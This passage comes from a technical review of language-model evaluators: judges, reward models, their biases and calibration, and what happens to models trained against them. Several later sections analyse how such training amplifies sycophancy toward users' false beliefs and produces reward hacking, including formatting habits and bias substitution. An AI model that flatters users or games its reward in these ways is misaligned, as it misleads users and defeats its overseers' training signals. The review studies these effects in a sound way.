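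Short context windows explain some of the fine-tuned judges' poor results. The judges' limits ranged from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to cut longer prompts. Selene 1 was right in both orders on 47% of completions that fitted and 18% of those that did not. But it was right in both orders on only 33% of chat pairs that fitted, so truncation can't explain all of the poor results.

Fine-tuning itself may not cause these judges' sensitivity to order. Skywork Critic, one of them, was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B, which Mittal and colleagues also tested as a prompted judge. On chat, the prompted model gave a valid and stable verdict on about 42% of pairs and Skywork Critic on about 83%. The two were close on completions, at 75% and 77%, and the prompted model was slightly ahead on edits, at 61% to 57%.

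Feng and colleagues also compared six fine-tuned judges, each with the model it started from. Using sets of similar answers, they measured how often the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

| Fine-tuned judge | Starting model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
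| Prometheus 2 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork Critic 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Fine-tuning reduced verdict changes in five of six cases, but all six judges remained far less stable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no extra training for judging and changed its verdict on 25% of pairs. This largely reconciles the two studies. The fine-tuned judges look worse beside leading general models because most of them started from weaker models, and fine-tuning made up only part of the difference. A stable judge is not necessarily accurate, because the judges could also declare ties, and one that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict.

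To find out what the judges and programmers were responding to, Mittal and colleagues had a language model score each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling. They then estimated how much weight each judge and the programmers gave to each criterion. With the judges pooled, their weights differed significantly from the programmers' on eight criteria. In chat, judges gave more weight than programmers to explanations of the code and less to detail specific to the problem. For completions and edits, judges gave less weight than programmers did to whether the code was explicit and clear. These findings are correlational and some of the criteria overlap, but they suggest that fine-tuned and general judges share some misjudgments about what programmers want.

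### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences on writing tasks, from poems to advertising copy, where correctness is less often an issue. The researchers collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers written by twenty language models. They removed answers with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the task. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same answer and the scores differed by at least one point.

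On average, fourteen prompted judges agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs, and seven models classed as reward models in the study agreed on 58.2%. Three of the seven, the RM-R1 models, account for the entire lead, and they are really fine-tuned judges because they reason in words before choosing. The other four, which give only a score, averaged 52.7%, slightly below the prompted judges. The best RM-R1 model reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The best prompted judge in English, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, reached 68.7%.

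Ying and colleagues attribute RM-R1's success to explicit reasoning. Reasoning can't be enough by itself, because another RM-R1 model of the same size, built on a different version of Qwen, scored only 56.8% in English. Several of the prompted judges also reason before they answer, and they did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on just 42% of Chinese pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 600, so o3's judgments seem to have conflicted with the annotators' preferences.

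The average for the four scoring models is less reliable than it appears because one of them, NVIDIA's AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics. AceMath's published English results also match those of a Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. No RM-R1 model was fine-tuned from any of the prompted judges, so the test can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model.

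*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. It uses pairs of stories that people posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same writing prompt, and labels the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. That story also had to be the later of the two, so that extra time online could not explain its lead. The researchers trained evaluators on 43,827 pairs posted before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 newer pairs.

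Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a judge, matched the votes in 58% of test pairs. A reward model built on a Llama model of the same size matched them in 78%, so fine-tuning raised agreement by about 20 points. The reward model also beat the best prompted judge, the much larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched 73%. But the training and test pairs came from the same forum, so the reward model could learn what that community likes, such as an unexpected twist or a clever punchline.

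*LitBench* also tested whether this advantage holds for stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each. Crowdworkers preferred the story it rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time, while the best prompted judge did no better than chance. The reward model kept some of its advantage, but 57% is modest given that crowdworkers were comparing its highest- and lowest-rated stories.

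Upvotes also have a length bias. Before the researchers balanced the data, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. A small reward model trained on the unbalanced data usually preferred the longer story, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%. Fine-tuning's advantage in *LitBench* therefore depends partly on how the researchers selected the training pairs.

Fine-tuned judges matched the votes less often when they wrote reasons first, the opposite of the effect Ying and colleagues describe. A judge that gave only a verdict matched the votes in 78% of pairs, while one that first wrote reasons matched them in 72%. The second judge had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, which may not describe what makes people like a story. The RM-R1 developers instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

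### New tasks and newer answers

Evaluators often face tasks and answers unlike those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues found that four of the first fine-tuned judges did worse in this situation. On its own test set, JudgeLM agreed with the labels 82% of the time, close to GPT-4's 84%. On MT-Bench, which includes multi-turn conversations, JudgeLM scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 67%. The misleading pairs in LLMBar were harder still for JudgeLM. Where the gap between the two was largest, JudgeLM chose the right answer 26% of the time and GPT-4 77%.

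The early judges had also lost much of the flexibility of a general model. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their usual output format and gave no reasoning. Telling another judge, Auto-J, to focus on factual accuracy made almost no difference to its results. Huang and colleagues describe such judges as single-task classifiers that produce text.

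These results are dated, since the judges were fine-tuned from the open models of 2023. The comparison with GPT-4 also cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a large difference in model size. Later fine-tuned judges have outperformed their starting models on data they were not trained on, as *OffsetBias* did on MT-Bench.

Fine-tuned judges may still become outdated, because the answers they judge keep changing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The older models correctly answered 17% to 26% of the competition maths problems in the main test, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the labels record correctness, not human preference. The researchers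 built judges on three models and trained each in three ways.

They measured ageing in two ways. Let A(judge, answers) be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders:

loss on newer answers = A(old judge, old answers) − A(old judge, new answers)

gain from retraining = A(new judge, new answers) − A(old judge, new answers)

Here, old judges are those trained on the older models' answers, and new judges are those trained on the newer models' answers. On the maths problems, all nine old judges did worse on newer answers than on older ones, while in eight of nine cases the new judges did worse on older answers. Most judges did best on the kind of answers they had trained on. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot, but that can't explain both results, because it would have made the older answers easier for the new judges too.

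The gain from retraining is a cleaner measure because both judges are tested on the same items, and it was positive every time. Judges trained only to imitate good verdicts gained little, while those trained with DPO gained up to 7.6 points. New judges did only slightly worse than old ones on older answers, and with DPO they sometimes did better. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch, because two of the three old judges nearly matched a fully retrained judge after some further training on newer answers.

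Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. Singh and colleagues found the largest drops in the largest model, which has 24 billion parameters.

The study did not track bias, but some biases could grow in the same way. For example, a reward model may have learned to favor headings because better answers used to have them. If newer models all use headings, then headings no longer identify the better answer, but the reward model will still add points for them. A prompted judge can also fall behind as answers change, but its developer can replace the underlying model without collecting new labels.

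### What a decisive test would hold fixed

A test that isolates fine-tuning would build five evaluators from one model. One would be a prompted judge with no further training. Two would be judges fine-tuned on the same pairs, one with human labels and the other with a language model's labels. The last two would be reward models trained on those same two sets of labels. Comparing the prompted judge with the other four would show the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing the two fine-tuned judges with each other, and the two reward models with each other, would show the effect of using human labels instead of a model's.

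Because most general models have already had preference training, researchers should repeat the test with the published copies of OLMo-2 from before and after that stage. They would also need a second model family, since the same labels can affect different base models differently.

The test pairs should come from a source that none of the evaluators trained on, and people, rather than one of the models under test, should check them. Each feature being tested, such as length, should appear in the better answer as often as in the worse one, so that an evaluator biased against long answers doesn't appear neutral. People should also vote on pairs that differ only in that feature, to measure how much they like it.

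Another weakness of the existing tests is their small size. To detect a difference of 5 points between two sensitivity rates near 20%, researchers need about 1,000 initially correct verdicts from each evaluator for each bias, or fewer if they compare the verdicts item by item. JudgeBiasBench has 200 to 300 for most biases and evaluators. The experiment with Qwen2.5 7B comes closest to the design described here because its judge and reward model started from the same model and used the same training data, but it did not compare human labels with a model's labels.

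## Does the evaluator know how sure to be?

A developer can pass doubtful pairs to a person, but only if the evaluator's confidence shows which pairs are doubtful. An evaluator is calibrated if 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. To measure how far an evaluator falls short, researchers usually sort its verdicts into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

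ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc_b is the share of the group's verdicts that are correct, and conf_b is the group's average confidence. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
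| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 11 percentage points. An evaluator that reported 74% confidence on every pair would have an ECE of zero, because 74 of the 100 verdicts are right, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 26 wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the evaluator gave to an outcome and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. This score is low only if the probabilities are calibrated and separate the reliable verdicts from the doubtful ones.

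### Confidence about facts and about people

For the apples problem, 90% confidence should mean that nine in ten such verdicts are correct. The choice between two poems about a goldfish has no correct answer, so 90% confidence can only mean that nine in ten people would choose the same poem. These two meanings conflict when most people are wrong. In the cathedral windows example, seven in ten members of the public chose the answer that repeats the myth. An evaluator calibrated to the public should give that answer a probability of 70%, while one calibrated to correctness should give it a probability near zero.

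Some papers, including *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also use "miscalibration" to mean how often an evaluator disagrees with the majority. This rate doesn't measure confidence. An evaluator that always sided with the majority would get a perfect score even if it was 99% confident on pairs where people split 60 to 40.

### How evaluators produce a confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a judge is is to ask it. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 14 prompted judges state their confidence on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Most of the judges were overconfident. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 12 points each, and were right on about 77% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64%, with an ECE of 18 points, and GPT-4o on only 50%, with an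 ECE of 39 points.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo scored 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring was probably stricter than one verdict per pair. JudgeBench's standard protocol presents each pair in both orders and combines the two verdicts. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each order, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right in both only 64% of the time. A stated confidence of 80% would then look 16 points too high, even though it is accurate for a single verdict. This effect can't exceed 25 points if mistakes are independent, so GPT-4o's error probably includes real overconfidence. However, a strong position bias could make the effect larger.

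A judge's confidence can also come from the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as its verdict. This takes almost no extra computation, but it works badly when the judge reasons first. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability shifts towards the verdict that the written reasoning supports. If a judge argues for A in six runs out of ten and for B in the other four, each run may end with a probability near 100% for its verdict, although 60% for A would be a better summary.

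Running the judge many times and counting its verdicts gives an estimate of its confidence, but takes many times the compute. The count measures how stable a verdict is, not whether it is right, so a judge that always rewards markdown would pick the markdown answer in every run, even if the other answer were better. For GPT-4o, Tian and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 47 points when confidence came from ten runs and 45 when it came from token probabilities, both worse than when the model stated its confidence.

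A reward model's confidence comes from the gap between the scores it gives two answers. That gap predicts only what the training labels recorded, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that an answer is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities has to measure calibration separately.

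### Why majority labels teach certainty

When several people compare two answers, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A reward model trained on these labels learns the probability that a majority will choose an answer, which is more extreme than the probability that one person will. Suppose 60% of people would choose answer 1. A model trained on every person's vote would learn a probability of 60%. A model trained on the majority's choice for many pairs like this one would learn about 68% with five raters per pair, and about 98% with 101.

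In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often human raters disagree in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). After setting aside pairs on which raters had at most slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of the disagreement they examined came from differences in taste. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

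Researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. One model predicted ratings on a five-point scale. When it was trained on combined ratings, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.34 points where raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reward models could recognise divided pairs, those on which annotators disagreed. They treated a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement and calculated how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2.

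Using every rater's label made the model less confident in general, but no better at recognising divided pairs (44%). On the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and where the model should have been sure, its average confidence fell from 79% to 67%. The model may miss divided pairs because their answers often differ visibly in length or format, and it responds to those differences with a large gap between the scores.

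A single score also can't show whether raters are all indifferent between two answers or evenly split, with each half strongly preferring a different one, because the average preference is zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, using all the ratings and the strength of each preference. These models identified divided pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted people's choices as accurately as ordinary reward models did. This modest improvement came from changing what the models had to predict.

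Prompted judges have a similar problem even without training on these labels. A judge with a standard prompt that allowed ties named a winner on 73% of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 76% of those where they strongly disagreed. Naming a winner on a divided pair is not necessarily wrong, since more annotators may prefer one answer, but the verdict doesn't show the disagreement. The judge's choices also followed a pattern on 21 prompts from another benchmark, WildBench, where some answers complied with a request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance.

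General models seem to have some information about where people disagree. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) measured models' certainty by how strongly they concentrated their probability on one label. In BABE, a media-bias dataset, people agreed more on texts where Sonnet 5 and Luna were more certain, though the pattern was weaker and uneven for Qwen3-32B. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and found them less certain where three human annotators disagreed. However, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research across several tasks in which models generally struggled to predict disagreement. These are mostly labelling tasks, so the results may not carry over to comparing two answers.

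### Training a judge to predict the vote

Training can also target the share of votes directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B to state the probability that a voter would prefer one answer to the other. In one method, the judge learned to reproduce the vote share on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. In the other, it learned by reinforcement learning from 50,000 pairs with one vote each, with the reward

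reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the judge gives to an answer, and y is 1 if the voter chose that answer and 0 otherwise. If 60% of voters would choose the answer, the average reward is 0.76 if the judge gives it 60%, 0.75 if it gives 50%, and 0.60 if it gives 100%. The average reward is highest when the judge states the true share, even though it never sees more than one vote per pair. A reward based only on picking the voter's choice would average 0.60 whatever confidence the judge stated.

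The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than people, with a random persona for each vote. The table compares methods on 1,000 new pairs with ten such votes each. The last two columns show how often the verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Method | ECE, Gemma | ECE, Qwen | Same verdict, Gemma | Same verdict, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 11.8 | 18.5 | 73% | 50% |
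| Token probabilities | 12.9 | 21.0 | 80% | 65% |
| Rescaled token probabilities | 8.3 | 15.3 | 80% | 65% |
| Trained on vote shares | 9.7 | 13.4 | 84% | 83% |
| Trained with the reward above | 8.8 | 10.2 | 89% | 90% |

Training nearly halved Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE). For Gemma, rescaling worked slightly better than either kind of training. Rescaling divides the gap between the scores behind "A" and "B" by a constant chosen on labelled examples. This makes the judge less certain but doesn't change which answer it prefers, so it can't correct a wrong verdict, while training with the reward raised Gemma's agreement with the majority vote from 81% to 87%.

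Position bias fell sharply in both models, but Li and colleagues also trained on every pair in both orders, which by itself pushes a judge to give the same verdict in either order. They did not test the reward for predicting vote shares without the swapped copies, so that reward may not have caused the drop.

The reward also did better than training on vote shares when each used 50,000 votes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger variety of pairs, though the two methods also used different training algorithms.

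The paper's only test against human preferences used PandaLM, where three experts had judged each pair of responses. Gemma trained with the reward matched the experts' majority on 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that training on simulated votes can carry over to people's choices, but the test doesn't measure whether the judge's probabilities match the share of people who agree.

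### A calibrated judge can still be biased

Maia Polo and colleagues write that well-calibrated scores by definition have no position bias relative to humans. This is true of an overall preference for one position, because if the probabilities for the first answer are calibrated, their average must equal the share of people who choose the first answer. The argument doesn't extend to a feature such as length, because the longer answer may come first or second.

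Suppose an evaluator is 70% confident in its preferred answer on each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them it prefers the longer answer, and 60% of people agree. In the other 100 it prefers the shorter one, and 80% agree. The average agreement is 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the evaluator overrates long answers by 10 points and underrates short ones by 10.

Typed decision models are a recent test case because some vendors advertise the models' probabilities as calibrated. These models, most of which are fine-tuned language models, take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a typed decision model can read both answers together, so the order of the answers can affect its output.

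Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight typed decision models and seven prompted judges the same twelve bias tests. They counted a bias only if a misleading change clearly altered more than 5% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. Each typed decision model had three to eight biases, including position and emotional tone. The five prompted judges from 2026 had almost no position bias.

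On general questions, the typed decision models' ECE ranged from 7 points for D1 to 25 for Solar Decide, which was 90% sure on average but right on 67% of pairs. Better calibration was not associated with less bias. The rank correlations between the calibration measures and average bias lay between −0.36 and 0.40, and changed sign between two sets of questions. Solar Decide had the worst calibration on general questions and the fewest detected biases, though its verdicts varied so much that some biases may have gone undetected. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they show that a model with a low ECE can still be biased.

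Confidence still helped identify verdicts that were easily reversed. Across most of the tests, a misleading change reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. Two changes to the better answer were exceptions. An invented citation reversed 14% of the most confident verdicts. An emotional tone reversed about half of them and lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of the effect of tone may reflect sound judgment, because the two original answers in that test differed mainly in clarity and the emotional rewrite may have made the better one less clear.

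Perplexity Decider and Clef are both fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B, which Lukassen and colleagues also tested as a prompted judge. When they added a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, the prompted Qwen changed 6% of its verdicts beyond chance, while Perplexity Decider changed 26% and Clef 27%. The fine-tuned models also received the request in a different form and wrote no explanation, so the training may not explain the gap.

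### A preference for confident answers

A reward model can give answers higher scores for expressing confidence, which is a different fault from being overconfident in its own scores. If people prefer confident answers, the model could predict their choices with perfect calibration and still score those answers higher.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues added a random confidence score to the end of answers from RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3. This happened with both the better answers in the original pairs, where a high score is reasonable, and the worse ones, where it misleads the user.

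Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else. That could be the raters' dislike of uncertain answers in HH-RLHF or associations already in the base model, but the experiment can't separate the two.

To correct the preference, Leng and colleagues took existing preference pairs and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then trained reward models further with the loss

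loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term rewards high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the rejected one. Afterwards, the tested reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers, and its choices between answers without confidence scores hardly changed. The correction needed no new human labels, but it trained the reward model only on explicit confidence scores, so it might not remove a preference for an assertive tone.

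### What human labels can add

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared three prompted judges with J1 judges fine-tuned from the same models in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. They also trained a probe on each judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict would match the label, using the Brier score as the loss. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The first column uses answers that can be checked for correctness, and the others use people's votes on the Arena website. For repeated runs, confidence is the share of ten runs that gave the most common verdict.

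| Judge | Stated, correctness | Stated, human votes | Repeated runs, human votes | Probe, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 17.4 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 21.3 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 13.1 | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 12.0 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 32B, prompted | 10.8 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 10.5 | 19.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

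Fine-tuning for judging had no consistent effect on stated confidence. It helped the larger Llama model on correctness and hurt the smaller one. It never changed the expected calibration error (ECE) against human votes by more than about 2 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human labels, but it shows that a judge can remain just as overconfident after extra training.

The probes did much better than stated confidence on the human votes, which were the same kind of data they were trained on. They also did better on JudgeBench, which was not in their training data. On RewardBench, where most verdicts were right, the probes' confidence was too low, and their ECE was 7 to 19 points, compared with 1 to 8 for stated confidence. Overconfidence adds little to the ECE when nearly every verdict is correct.

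A developer without access to a judge's activations can correct its output instead. Maia Polo and colleagues convert a prompted judge's probabilities into a score, then use a small set of human labels to fit a regression that predicts people's ratings from that score. The regression can also include features such as length, which corrects for the judge's tendency to rate long answers higher than people do. Across six judges, the method improved accuracy and calibration.

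Such corrections may fail on other kinds of pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calibration on one set of comparisons does not guarantee calibration on another. For example, among typed decision models, Clef's expected calibration error was 18 points on general questions and 2 on factual ones, while Kev's was 10 on general questions and 20 on factual ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

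Human labels can therefore improve calibration if the training target is the probability that a person will agree, as it is for the probes and the regression. Majority labels do not distinguish a narrow win from a unanimous one, and adding individual votes to an ordinary reward model did not help it recognise pairs that divided people. Rewarding a judge for predicting individual votes is promising, but the main evidence comes from votes simulated by Gemini. Even if the method works equally well with real votes, the judge's confidence will only show how many people are likely to agree. A developer who wants to know how likely an answer is to be correct needs labels that record correctness.

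## What happens to a model trained against each evaluator

Training against an evaluator that ranks most pairs correctly can still give a model a strong formatting habit. When many answers are otherwise similar, a small bonus for formatting can determine which ones training makes more likely.

In theory, the policy that best balances a high reward against the penalty for drifting from its starting point gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

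π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_old is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π_old.

Suppose the starting policy uses lists in half of its answers, lists make no difference to quality, and the evaluator adds the 0.64 points that lists were worth in the Skywork data. With β = 1, the trained policy would use lists in 65.5% of its answers, the same share as in the labels. With β = 0.1, the odds of a list would grow by a factor of exp(6.4), about 600, and the policy would use lists more than 99% of the time. If the labels favoured lists only 51% of the time, lists would be worth 0.04 points, and training with β = 0.1 would still raise their share to 60%.

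The habit can also lead a policy to choose a structured answer over a plain one with better content. If the better content earns the plain answer 0.41 more points, as in the earlier example, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would still choose the structured answer 91% of the time.

Ranking tests can't show how far training against an evaluator will move a model. Lamparth points out that doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Training against two evaluators that agree on every pair can therefore produce different policies.

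The size of the bonus for lists matters less if the developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If 16 answers are equally good and each has a 50% chance of containing a list, any bonus for lists makes an answer with a list win unless none of the 16 has one. The chance of that is 1 in 65,536.

The same reasoning applies to prompted judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a prompted judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and noise. Reward hacking is then training that raises the bias instead of the quality. Real training usually stops before reaching the theoretical optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

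### How agreement with the user grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a policy agree more with users who are wrong. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a given prompt, the policy's rate of agreement changes by

Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of exp(r / β) over the same answers. Agreement rises if exp(r / β) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When β is large, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups.

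When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. With β = 1, training lowers agreement from 50% to 33%. With β = 0.1, training raises it to 99.9%, almost entirely through the answers that score 2. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user, there are few agreeing answers for training to amplify.

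Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. They measure rater bias as the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs, where P is the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer. When a Bradley-Terry model can fit people's preferences exactly, agreeing answers earn a higher average reward if and only if this measure is positive. When the fit is imperfect, the bias must be large enough to outweigh its errors.

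The learned reward can favour correction even when most votes go to the agreeing answer. Suppose the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, where it is obviously false. It wins 54% of all votes, but the measure is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction. A few pairs with near-unanimous votes for correction can therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement.

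Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena, where voters judge replies to their own messages, did show the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, but nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

One experiment tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. It used factual questions with added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, the reward models would push a model trained against them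 towards the user's mistake, though they favoured correction on most prompts.

The researchers then used best-of-N to check whether these scores predict behaviour. They had measured the difference in scores on another model's answers, so this tested the prediction on new ones. Choosing from more answers made the winner agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts.

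The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour but does not test the link from labels to reward. Testing that second link would require training reward models on labels with different amounts of bias. Since reward models also inherit preferences from their base models, rater bias may explain only part of the difference.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief:

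λ = max(0, β log(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a few high scores, λ is zero when β = 1. When β = 0.1, λ is 0.70, which is just enough to bring agreement back to 50%. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, training with this penalty produces the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

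The penalty does not remove agreement that was there before training. It also requires a detector for agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved that the penalty is optimal in theory but did not train a policy with it.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising one feature also changes others, because the features of an answer tend to occur together. Lamparth calls it reward bias substitution when training shifts from the penalised feature to another irrelevant one. In a simple mathematical version, features follow a normal distribution and the reward is their sum. Removing the reward for length then changes the average of another feature f by

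−Cov(length, f) / β

If longer answers tend to express more doubt, removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. If longer answers also tend to be better, removing that reward lowers the quality of the policy's answers.

Lamparth tested this by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against one of Skywork's newer reward models. Some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. The table compares the model before and after training, and each trained result is an average over four runs.

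| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error, points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy with the larger penalty answered fewer of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty did not cause this drop. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not fall in any run, so testing only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the TriviaQA answers, but it only had to check whether they matched a known answer, so any bias about style probably had little effect on the grades.

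The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the growth in calibration error came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the policy was earning more reward by sounding confident, and the penalty may have reduced accuracy in another way. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

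Tests of a reward model on its own can miss such problems. Lamparth re-examined a published correction that adjusts scores to remove their overall relationship with length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were combined. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Lamparth also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce bias, and none reported enough about the resulting policies to rule out substitution.

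### Rubrics that reward longer answers

Policies can also learn to write longer answers without a reward model trained on preferences. As evidence, Lamparth cites *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. A prompted judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

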